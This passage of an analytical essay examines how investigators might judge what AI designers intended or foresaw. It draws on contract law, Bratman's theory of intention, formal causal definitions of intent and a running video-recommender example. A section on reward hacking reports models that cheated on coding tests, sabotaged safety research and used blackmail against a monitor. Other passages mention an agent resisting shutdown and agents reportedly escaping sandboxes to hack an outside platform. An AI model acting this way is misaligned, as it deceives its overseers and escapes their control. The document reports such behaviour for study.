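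Extinction is the easy case to judge. The generals may not have thought about it, but they would have rejected it at once, since they could not win the war if everyone died. Suppose instead that Country A wins but loses a third of its own people. Some of its generals might call this a victory and others a disaster, and many would have had no limit in mind when the war began. In this case, their intentions seem too incomplete to determine whether the outcome was intended.

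Byrnes calls the distinction between an AGI doing what its designers specifically intended and doing what they never wanted "pretty solid" rather than "rock solid", because he accepts that some cases are unclear. But he thinks these are edge cases that we can usually put aside. For example, if a power-seeking AGI kills everyone, its designers clearly did not intend it to.

Byrnes seems right about catastrophes of that sort, since nobody needs a theory of intention to know that engineers don't want their own product to kill them. But edge cases in a discussion of extinction can be common elsewhere. Designers of commercial products often have firm views about extreme outcomes and none about moderate ones, such as somewhat less sleep or a somewhat biased ranking. Many disputes that reach an investigator will concern moderate outcomes. Byrnes allows that the vagueness of intentions may matter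 more to people who work on other problems.

### Unforeseen solutions

Wolf-Brenner shows that an outcome the designers did not foresee is not always contrary to their intention. He criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In Bostrom's example, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles.

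Designers often hope for surprising solutions like AlphaGo's Move 37. If every unforeseen route to a goal violated their intentions, that move would be perverse, and so would a trick that simulated agents found when researchers trained them to play hide-and-seek. The hiders built shelters, and the seekers learned to get over them by surfing on crates, which exploited the way the simulation handled movement.

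An outcome can be unforeseen without going against the designers' intention, so it is more helpful to ask whether they would have accepted it. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win and would have been delighted with Move 37. Designers would not accept a system that paralysed people's faces. The crate surfing is a fine result if the researchers wanted inventive play, but a fault if they wanted agents that could cope with realistic physics.

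Wolf-Brenner also imagines a vegetarian who asks someone for a sandwich without mentioning their diet and gets ham and cheese. He thinks we shouldn't blame the person who made it or say that intentions were violated. The point about blame is fair, but the vegetarian still didn't get what they wanted. With AI, the people who gave the vague instructions also built the system, and often sell what it produces to others, so they aren't excused just because the system is.

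### How courts fill gaps

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with a similar problem in contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would set out what each party owes in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why people rarely manage to write one, and find that most of the reasons have counterparts in AI.

| Why a contract has a gap | Why an AI objective has a gap |
|---|---|
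| The parties did not think of the situation | The designers did not think of it |
| Working out more terms would cost too much | More engineering would cost too much |
| A court could not verify the facts | Nobody knows how to build the goal into a reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate later | The designers plan to revise the reward later |

They conclude that faulty reward specifications are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A gap alone is therefore weak evidence of what the designers wanted, but the reason for the gap can be better evidence. If the video app's designers never thought about sleep, they did not know about the gap. They did know about it when they released the app if they had considered sleep and decided that measuring it would cost too much, or that they could add it after launch.

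Sometimes it is wise to leave out something even if it is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who considered paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers paid this way might spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary could be better. By the same reasoning, the app's designers might have protected sleep by putting less weight on minutes watched, even if they couldn't measure sleep.

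When a contract has a gap, other rules can fill it. Suppose designers train a robot to carry boxes across an empty room and reward it for each box. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows her contract has *implied terms*, which courts and custom supply, and that she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job if she broke it. Similarly, someone who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas doesn't expect to pay if the peas are rotten, even if nobody wrote that down.

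In the 1939 English case *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries*, the judge MacKinnon gave a well-known test for implied terms in a contract. A term is implied if it is so obvious that the parties would have answered "Oh, of course!" if an officious bystander had suggested it while they were bargaining. This is close to asking whether an AI system's designers would have rejected an outcome if someone had raised it.

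A fixed rule such as "don't break things" would not be an adequate substitute. If the boxes contained equipment that doctors urgently needed for injured patients, few people would care about the vase. But the vase might also be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that AI systems will need to be able to learn what a community would condemn in a given situation, because no designer could list every case in advance.

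The comparison with contracts is limited as a way to judge intention. A court that fills a gap in a contract is interpreting an agreement between the parties, but the video app's users never agreed to its objective function. If a court held that the recommender should not ruin people's sleep, it would be stating what the designers *ought* to have included, regardless of what they intended. Filling gaps this way makes it easier to show that designers were at fault than that they intended the harm.

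### What happens to the things a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study when optimising an incomplete objective is harmful. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off whenever any of them increases. A robot is given a proxy objective that depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute can mean decreasing another. The robot keeps changing the world to bring the proxy as close as possible to its highest achievable value.

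Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the attributes' *squares* cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The rows below show one path the system could take, with starting values invented for illustration.

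| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Total utility rises at first, because revenue and engagement started low and were worth improving, but it then falls and ends below its starting level. A designer who looked only at the proxy would think the system was succeeding the whole time.

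The general theorem has a harsher conclusion. Under certain conditions, optimising *any* fixed proxy that omits something people value will eventually push total utility below any given level. The first condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is *compact* (closed and bounded). Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns guarantee compactness, given some further technical assumptions. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

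As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, which does not include that attribute. In the four-attribute example, the damage stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no resources. In the general model, reducing an attribute always frees resources, so an omitted attribute can keep falling until it reaches its minimum.

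Designers who optimise a narrow proxy very hard should therefore not be surprised if something they left out gets worse. But they cannot tell from the theorem which attribute will suffer or when, and early results may reflect real improvement. The theorem also assumes a fixed objective and a system that keeps optimising it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the outcome can be much better without these assumptions. If the system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. Designers can also keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than they can react. So whether designers kept checking and revising their objective is some evidence of what they cared about.

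Other theoretical work also finds that proxies are not always harmful. It builds on *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases where optimising the proxy maximises the true goal from cases where it minimises the goal. The outcome depends heavily on how often the proxy and the goal differ by an extreme amount.

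The effect of an incomplete specification also depends on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. With a much less capable system, even a crude proxy can make things better than they are now. An objective's good record in an older system is therefore weak evidence that it will work well in a much more capable one.

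### Telling a model that a shortcut is allowed

An objective is only part of a design specification. Experiments on *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a scoring flaw to get a high score without doing the task, show that the instructions given with the objective can change what a model learns from it.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that presented the cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The likely explanation is that models learn to associate cheating with bad character from the text they first train on, and that telling them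 the cheating is acceptable breaks this association.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same effect in Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. Nearly all the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. Those that had permission to cheat scored about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. One of these tests gave the model a chance to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced.

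The effect is not reliable, however. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) looked at whether permission during training reduces later cheating. A model trained without permission cheated 53.6% of the time even when the prompt explicitly forbade cheating, compared with 23% to 45% across four prompts when training included permission. Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour can also stay hidden. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code for users who said they wanted it for teaching. The model answered ordinary questions almost perfectly, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful or hostile when the questions resembled the training prompts.

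A model may state the right belief and still misbehave. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended that view when challenged. But when it later learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models that had never seen the documents.

These experiments should make an investigator cautious about inferring intentions from training materials. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on programming solutions that worked only for the test provided, and added an instruction asking for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. When tested without the instruction, the model wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than a model trained on the same examples without the instruction. Anyone who found that instruction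 in a company's files might conclude that the designers wanted broken code, when they were trying to prevent it.

A prohibition can mislead in the opposite direction. It is fair evidence that the designers had ruled something out, but much weaker evidence if they knew they were still rewarding the system for doing it.

### Published behaviour documents

Some companies now publish statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the Spec would help make clear when something was "a bug vs. a decision". Anthropic gave a similar reason for openness when it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, saying that people could tell which of the model's behaviours were intended.

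These documents settle some cases. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The Model Spec already contained a rule against sycophancy, so OpenAI could hardly have defended the flattery as a deliberate choice, and it did not try to. If a model refuses a request that the published rules require it to refuse, a user may dislike the rule but cannot reasonably call the refusal a malfunction. A company that has written down its decision about a behaviour cannot later claim to have had no view on it.

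But the documents are incomplete specifications too. Anthropic acknowledges that the constitution leaves many questions open, and asks Claude to interpret unclear passages in whatever way makes the document most coherent, in light of the text, the reasons given and Anthropic's broader intentions. Claude is therefore interpreting a document that is also used to judge its own behaviour. If Claude fills a gap in a way that Anthropic did not expect, the text may not show whether the result is a fault.

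A company writes its published rules partly for the public, and it may train its models on something else. An investigator would want to compare the version in force when the company released the model with the training rewards and the release tests. If the video app's company had published a rule against encouraging children to watch after midnight, Version B's extra viewing by children would count as a fault by the company's own standard, but its extra viewing by adults would remain an open question.

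Even a rule that openly allowed late-night recommendations for adults would show only that the company had chosen this *behaviour*, not whether the company wanted the lost sleep, needed it to make money or simply put up with it.

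## Testing whether an outcome was an aim, a means or a side effect

An investigator has to find out what part, if any, users' lost sleep played in the company's reasons for choosing version B, because the release alone does not show the company's attitude to that outcome. Philosophers have described how people behave towards outcomes they intend, and computer scientists have turned a similar idea into a calculation.

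### Bratman's three marks

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman compares two wartime bombers (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*). Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrorise the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant next to a school. He knows the children will die and has worried about it a lot, but has decided that the damage to the enemy's war effort outweighs their deaths. Common sense suggests that the deaths are a means for Terror Bomber and a side effect for Strategic Bomber, although both expect them.

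Both men could say that they regretted the deaths, so it helps to find a difference in what they do. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes people as planners who settle some things in advance so that they can coordinate what they do later. He uses this idea to give three marks of intending an outcome.

Someone who intends an outcome has to *work out how to achieve it*. Terror Bomber must find out when the school is full, whereas Strategic Bomber has no reason to. They also *rule out plans that would prevent it*. If both bombers realise that a troop movement they are considering would make the enemy evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has to drop the idea or change his target, but Strategic Bomber can go ahead and would presumably be relieved. Finally, someone who intends an outcome *adjusts when things go off course*. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber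 targets that building instead.

For the video app, an investigator might look for evidence like this.

| Mark | Late-night viewing | Serious sleep problem |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how to achieve it | Staff test which videos keep people watching past midnight | Nobody studies how to make the problem more common |
| Ruling out conflicting plans | Managers reject a bedtime reminder because it would reduce viewing | Managers would accept a cure that cost no viewing |
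| Adjusting when it fails | Engineers get an alert when late viewing drops, and restore it | If the problem disappeared, nobody would try to bring it back |

If the records looked like this, the company intended the late viewing but not the sleep problem. The alert may be the best evidence, because companies tend to monitor the numbers they care about.

The mark about conflicting plans can mislead, however. Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that they are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible, since he will probably miss at least one. If he hits a target, he hits it intentionally, but he can't have intended to hit each of them without having inconsistent plans. He concludes that people can do something intentionally without having intended that very thing. Similarly, a company might launch two rival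 products knowing that only one can survive. An investigator shouldn't infer from the conflict that the company wasn't trying to make either succeed.

### Double effect and Scanlon's objection

The difference between the bombers is central to the *doctrine of double effect*, a principle from Catholic moral philosophy that goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains the principle that causing a harm as a side effect of doing good is sometimes permissible, even if causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. Under the doctrine, Strategic Bomber may be acting permissibly while Terror Bomber is not.

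A company cannot invoke the doctrine just by showing that it did not intend a harm. The good it sought must also be important enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine require people to minimise the harm and consider less damaging alternatives. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine might intend only to relieve the pain, but the doctrine would not excuse him. The political philosopher Michael Walzer adds that people who cause such harms must be willing to accept some risk or give up some benefit to reduce them. The video app's company might have to give up part of the 20 million units a day.

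T. M. Scanlon, another philosopher, thinks intentions do not normally settle whether an act is permissible. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008) he imagines an air force commander asking the prime minister whether a raid on a munitions plant would be permissible, given that it would also kill civilians and so weaken support for the war. It would be odd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on what the commander intends. The prime minister needs to know what the raid would do and whether there is enough reason for it.

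Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, explains that Scanlon separates the permissibility of an act from its meaning and from blame, so intentions can still matter ethically. A user could reasonably feel differently about a company that wanted her to lose sleep than about one that regretted it, even if neither should have released version B. Wołk suggests that Scanlon may overlook the doctrine's practical usefulness in some dilemmas, but still considers Scanlon's framework a viable alternative.

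Scanlon seems right about decisions people haven't made yet. A committee choosing between versions A and B should look at what each will do to users, and can ignore the product manager's motives. But an investigator who arrives after the harm is usually asking about blame, and Scanlon himself holds that intention matters to blame.

### What if it had been going to happen anyway?

Bratman's third mark concerns what people do when an outcome fails to happen. The formal definitions of intention use the opposite case, in which the outcome was going to happen anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who waters her plants and so makes them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so we can say that she intends to make them grow.

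Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a formal test for whether an agent intended an outcome. They assume that the agent assigns a number, called a *utility*, to each way things could turn out. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The test is whether some other action would have been at least as good as the chosen one if the outcome were going to happen regardless.

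Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies this to a standard legal example in which a man blows up his own plane in flight to collect the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to him, and going shopping instead is worth 1. Ashton does not say how much the man minds killing the passengers, so the value of −50 for their deaths in the table below is an assumption.

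| What happens | Utility for the owner |
|---|---|
| He plants the bomb | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| He goes shopping | 1 |
| He goes shopping and the insurer pays anyway | 1 + 100 = 101 |
| He goes shopping and the passengers die anyway | 1 − 50 = −49 |

If the payout were guaranteed, he would prefer to go shopping, so he intended to get the payout. If the deaths were guaranteed, he would still prefer to plant the bomb, so he did not intend the deaths.

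In symbols, let a be the agent's action, a′ an alternative, u utility, E expected value and O′ a set of outcomes. The agent intends to affect everything in O′ if, for at least one alternative,

E[u | a] ≤ E[u | a′, with O′ fixed as it would be under a]

and if no smaller part of O′ satisfies the same inequality.

O′ can contain several outcomes because people can have several reasons for one action. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and gains 50 units from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing one death at a time would therefore imply, absurdly, that he intended neither. If both deaths were guaranteed, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intended both.

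The condition about smaller parts, known as *minimality*, excludes irrelevant outcomes. Without it, one could add the passengers' deaths to the insurance payout and call the pair intended, since shopping would then be worth 1 + 100 − 50 = 51, more than 50. But the payout satisfies the inequality by itself, so the pair is not minimal.

The result can also depend on which alternatives one considers. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken one that paid the same and pleased his parents. If the alternative is having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but if the alternative is the other job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which alternatives to consider.

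### Ward's correction

The inequality identifies what an agent was trying to affect, but not which result the agent was trying to get. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an intended result must be possible given the action, and must be the best of the possible results from the agent's point of view. They admit that this sounds strange in some cases. Under their definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5 million jackpot, though we would normally say that she hopes to win it.

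Ward and colleagues show that requiring an intended outcome to be the best result leads to worse mistakes. Their example is a recommender that gets a reward when its user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest reward, although nothing it recommends can make this happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, but does not intend the ordinary watching it chose the videos to produce.

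The video app's designers could face the same problem. Suppose that on one night in 100 a football final keeps everyone up, and people watch for 30 minutes after midnight whichever version they have. On other nights they watch for 6 minutes after midnight with version B and not at all with version A. Thirty minutes is the best result for the company, so under the older definition the designers intended the 30 minutes but not the 6, even though they could not affect the 30.

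Ward and colleagues correct this by linking each outcome to the circumstances, or *settings*, in which it occurs. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if that outcome belongs to some set Y, and that setting to some set W, such that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as under π, but only in the settings W]

and no smaller Y or W would do. (Strictly, each outcome in Y can have its own W.) Fixing the late viewing on the night of the final changes nothing, because it is the same under both versions, so that night drops out of W. The ordinary nights remain.

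They prove that under this definition an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision was an actual cause of that outcome, according to its own model of the world. They also prove that any intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. The definition covers means as well as aims. For example, a robot built to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans and to resist being switched off if it can't fetch the coffee otherwise.

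### Ashton's definition of oblique intention

Both definitions cover only direct intention, so neither implies that the plane's owner intended to kill anyone. English law can still treat him as a murderer. In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, Ashton (2022) warns that merely calling a harm a "side effect" tacitly lowers responsibility for it.

Ashton defines oblique intention separately. Someone who intends one result obliquely intends another if he thinks it almost certain that his action will cause it, or almost certain that it will come about if he gets what he wants. The second possibility matters if the plan will probably fail. In Ashton's example, the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, so the passengers will probably live. But they will die if it explodes and the insurer pays, so the owner obliquely intends their deaths. To make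 this formal, Ashton replaces "almost certain" with a threshold C:

P(harm | action) > C, or P(harm | action and intended result) > C

An investigator can apply this test without knowing the agent's utilities, which is especially useful when the agent is unwilling to reveal them. But the test also counts trivial side effects as intended. Ashton notes that, under this test, the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping. The test can also count blameless side effects, so Ashton discusses an exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the harm, such as a father who throws his child from a burning building knowing that the fall will cause serious injury.

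If the video app's designers were almost certain that some users would develop a serious sleep problem, they obliquely intended this, though not that any particular user would. (How sure someone must be to count as practically certain in law is a further matter.)

Ashton also lists twelve requirements for any definition of intention. Several are hardly controversial: the agent must have had a choice, must have acted, and must have been able to know about the result. Others rule out easy mistakes. A directly intended result need not be likely, as with the distant assassin, and anyone who intends an end also intends the necessary means. Intention depends on how things looked to the agent when he acted, so facts that came to light later can't change it. It also doesn't depend on success, so the bomb's owner had the same intention even if the bomb is a dud.

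Ashton's own definition of *direct* intention is less convincing. It allows an "implicit aim" whenever the agent could have done something less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this as a description of how courts infer aims from conduct. Someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny meaning to harm them. But taken literally, the definition makes almost every avoidable side effect directly intended. The plane's owner could have done something harmless instead, so he would directly intend the deaths that Ashton uses to illustrate oblique intention. The video app's company could have kept version A, so it would directly intend the sleep problem. Passing up a safer alternative may be evidence of an aim, but it shouldn't be part of the definition.

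### From artificial agents to design teams

These definitions were meant mainly for artificial agents. They are harder to apply to the people who build a system, partly because the system and its builders may have different objectives. The recommender's objective is minutes watched, while the company's is presumably money, so the recommender may intend people to watch for longer even if its designers don't. Ashton suggests that an algorithm's intention could be useful evidence of its owner's without being the same thing.

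Designers' values are also harder to discover than an algorithm's objective, which an engineer can look up. As the trial judge told the jury in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case that Ashton quotes, "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and see his intent. People are less consistent than the definitions assume, too. A product manager may settle for a version that seems good enough instead of maximising anything.

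The engineer, the product manager and the board may have wanted and known different things, so an investigator should do the calculation separately for each before trying it for the company. The problem of many hands arises in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of fishermen who overfish until the stocks collapse, because each can say that his own restraint would probably have made no difference. They suggest also treating the fishermen as one agent, which could have acted differently, but leave open how to divide the blame among its members. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, provide causal models for several agents with different goals, which they say cover earlier models of blame and intention. An investigator would still have to find out each person's goals.

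With an AI system, researchers can sometimes skip these questions by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there, or at least not its only reason. Another agent, trained with coins in various places, did change its route.

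Researchers tried the same test on the language model GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it told him to take the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get him medical help.

But the test can go wrong if guaranteeing the outcome changes something else. When a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it did so. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The word "C-4" probably alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A naive reading of the test would instead take the refusal to show that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make explosives.

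Nobody can rerun a company's decision like this. An investigator could ask the product manager whether she would have kept version A if the late-night minutes had been coming anyway, but the question might alert her to the problem, much as "C-4" alerted GPT-4. It is probably better to look for times when something similar happened. For example, if a holiday had already pushed up late viewing, the investigator could check whether the company postponed the features meant to increase it.

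### The calculation for the video app

Suppose the company cares only about revenue less extra cost, and chose version B, which yields 6.4 units per user a day, over version A. The test is whether A would have yielded at least 6.4 units if a given outcome of B had been guaranteed.

| Guaranteed under version A | Yield of version A | At least 6.4? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | No |
| 6 late-night minutes | 6.6 | Yes |
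| Serious sleep problem in 1 user in 1,000 | 6.0 | No |
| Both of these | 6.6 | Yes |
| Extra running cost of 0.2 | 5.8 | No |

The late-night minutes raise version A to 6.6, because the company would earn another 0.6 from them without paying the extra 0.2. The only smaller set is the empty one, which leaves version A at 6.0. The set containing just the late-night minutes is therefore minimal, and the company intended them.

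The sleep problem fails the test by itself. The sleep problem and the late-night minutes pass together, but only because the minutes would pass without the sleep problem, so the combination is not minimal. The same is true of any larger set that includes the sleep problem. The company therefore did not intend the sleep problem, just as it did not intend the extra running cost.

Ward and colleagues also require the set of settings to be minimal. In a month of 30 similar nights, guaranteeing the late-night minutes on 20 of them would be enough, since 6.0 + 0.6 × 20/30 = 6.4, but 19 would be too few. A minimal set therefore covers 20 nights, and every night belongs to some such set, so the company intended the late viewing on all 30.

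The late viewing was a means of making money rather than an aim. If people had watched the extra six minutes but advertisers had paid nothing for them, version B would have yielded 6.0 − 0.2 = 5.8, less than version A, and the company would not have chosen it.

These results do not depend on how much the company minded the harm, as long as it still chose version B. Suppose it minded the harm as much as losing 0.1 units per user a day. Version B is then worth 6.3. Version A is worth 6.5 with the late-night minutes guaranteed, assuming that the late viewing still harms people's sleep, and 5.9 with only the sleep problem guaranteed. The test therefore gives the same result for a company that agonised over the harm as for one that never considered it, although most people would judge the two companies differently.

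The result does change if the company profits from the harm. Suppose it also sells sleeping tablets and earns an average of 0.3 units per user per day from people whose sleep version B has ruined. Version B is now worth 6.7.

| Guaranteed under version A | Value of version A | At least 6.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep problem, with tablet sales | 6.3 | No |
| Version B's revenue from viewing | 6.6 | No |
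| Both of these | 6.9 | Yes |

The two outcomes are enough only together, so they form a minimal set and the company intended both. Like Louis, it had two reasons for acting. If the tablets earned only 0.1, version B would be worth 6.5 and the revenue from viewing would be enough without them. The sleep problem would then be a bonus that the company did not intend.

This assumes that the decision-makers knew the figures. The board did not know when people were watching, so it could have intended the extra revenue but not the late viewing as such. Still, calculating the figures is a useful check on intuition, especially because people are more likely to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it.

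### The problem of closeness

The calculation separates watching videos at one in the morning from losing sleep, and classifies only the watching as intended. The two may seem almost the same event to someone lying in bed with a phone. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. A harm can be so close to a person's means that it seems absurd to say they intended the means but not the harm.

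In a 1967 example from Philippa Foot, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him use dynamite to clear the way. They might say that they intended to blow him to pieces but not to kill him, since they would have been delighted if he had somehow survived.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that their own definition allows this sort of excuse. In their example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting him and for his death, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends to kill him. They conclude that intention is "very much model dependent".

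The closeness problem also affects the result that late viewing was intended. The calculation treated "late-night minutes" as one outcome, but an investigator could separate the six extra minutes from the time of night. Version A yields 6.6 if it is guaranteed six extra minutes at any hour, but 6.0 if it is guaranteed only that some of the existing viewing moves past midnight. On this model, which the company would presumably prefer, it intended the extra viewing but not its lateness. However, people have to be awake to watch, so if version B works by keeping them awake, their being awake is a step between the release and the revenue and may well count as a means.

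This kind of excuse does not always work. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that Terror Bomber could claim to need the children only to *seem* dead until the war was over. Under the calculation, their deaths are still a means, because they will seem dead by being dead, and if their deaths were guaranteed, the enemy would be terrorised without the raid. The man in the cave is a harder case because his death does not help clear the exit.

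Philosophers have proposed several solutions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says no clear resolution has emerged. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating two events as a single variable if the agent can't imagine one without the other. This would deal with the explorers if they had thought no further about it, but it gives an advantage to people with vivid imaginations. It also wouldn't count the serious sleep problem as intended, since 999 in 1,000 users of version B didn't get it.

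*The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (FitzPatrick, 2006) instead asks whether the means merely *causes* the harm or *constitutes* it. In the circumstances, the man's death consists in his being blown to pieces and isn't a later effect of it, so the explorers can't intend one without the other. The answer is less clear for the man on the loop of track if he dies of his injuries an hour later. It would be strange if the intention to kill him depended on how long he took to die.

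This is probably the most useful answer for an investigator, despite such cases. Being awake at one in the morning is part of watching a video then, so if the company intended the late viewing, it also intended to keep people awake. A serious sleep problem is a later effect that most late viewers never experience, so the company did not intend it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something in order to benefit from their involvement, instead of whether the agent intended the harm itself. He calls harming people in this way *direct agency*, which he says needs more justification than causing the same harm indirectly. The explorers used the man's body in this way, or at least did something to it on purpose, and it makes no difference whether they wanted him dead. The video app's company deliberately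 involved its users in late viewing and profited from it, so causing the sleep problem would also count as direct agency.

This account of direct agency covers too many cases. A restaurant deliberately gets people to eat its food and profits when they do, so a diner's unexpected allergic reaction would count as direct agency. A robotaxi company needs its passengers but not the pedestrians its cars pass, so it would need a stronger justification for injuring a passenger than for injuring a pedestrian, even though the pedestrian never agreed to take part. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others raises a related difficulty. Defenders of double effect usually say that he merely foresees his death, but he deliberately uses his own body as a shield. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else had pushed him onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended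 the harm to him.

Lawyers can avoid much of the problem by relying on oblique intention. If the explorers were virtually certain that the dynamite would kill the man, a court does not have to decide whether his death was part of their means or just very close to it. But courts then need other ways to excuse people such as surgeons, who knowingly injure their patients to save them. For the video app, the answer would depend on what the designers expected to happen to people's sleep and how sure they were.

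## Establishing what the designers foresaw and how likely it was

If the video app's product manager says she had no idea that version B would harm anyone's sleep, an investigator needs records from before the release to check her claim. Once people know about a harm, they tend to think it was obvious all along, and anyone who might be blamed has a reason to understate what they foresaw.

### Evidence of foresight

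Tests before release are usually the best evidence, because their results can show how much harm the designers expected and when they learned of the risk. But a result is evidence only about the people who saw it. An engineer's survey doesn't prove that the board knew of a risk unless a memo or email passed the survey on. Memos can also show how people interpreted a result, for example that they thought it was a fluke.

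Earlier incidents give designers notice that a kind of harm can happen. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, dated 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits describe an incident that July in which hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from protected environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked an outside platform. They say OpenAI did not find out for days. After July, no leading developer could call an escape of that kind unforeseeable, whatever it had expected before.

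Published research is weaker evidence, since designers may not have read it. Hilbert cites a meta-analysis of 151 independent audits, which found that roughly 8 to 10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful, though this figure isn't about sleep. The maker of a recommender system probably ought to know this finding, but that doesn't show that anyone at the company did.

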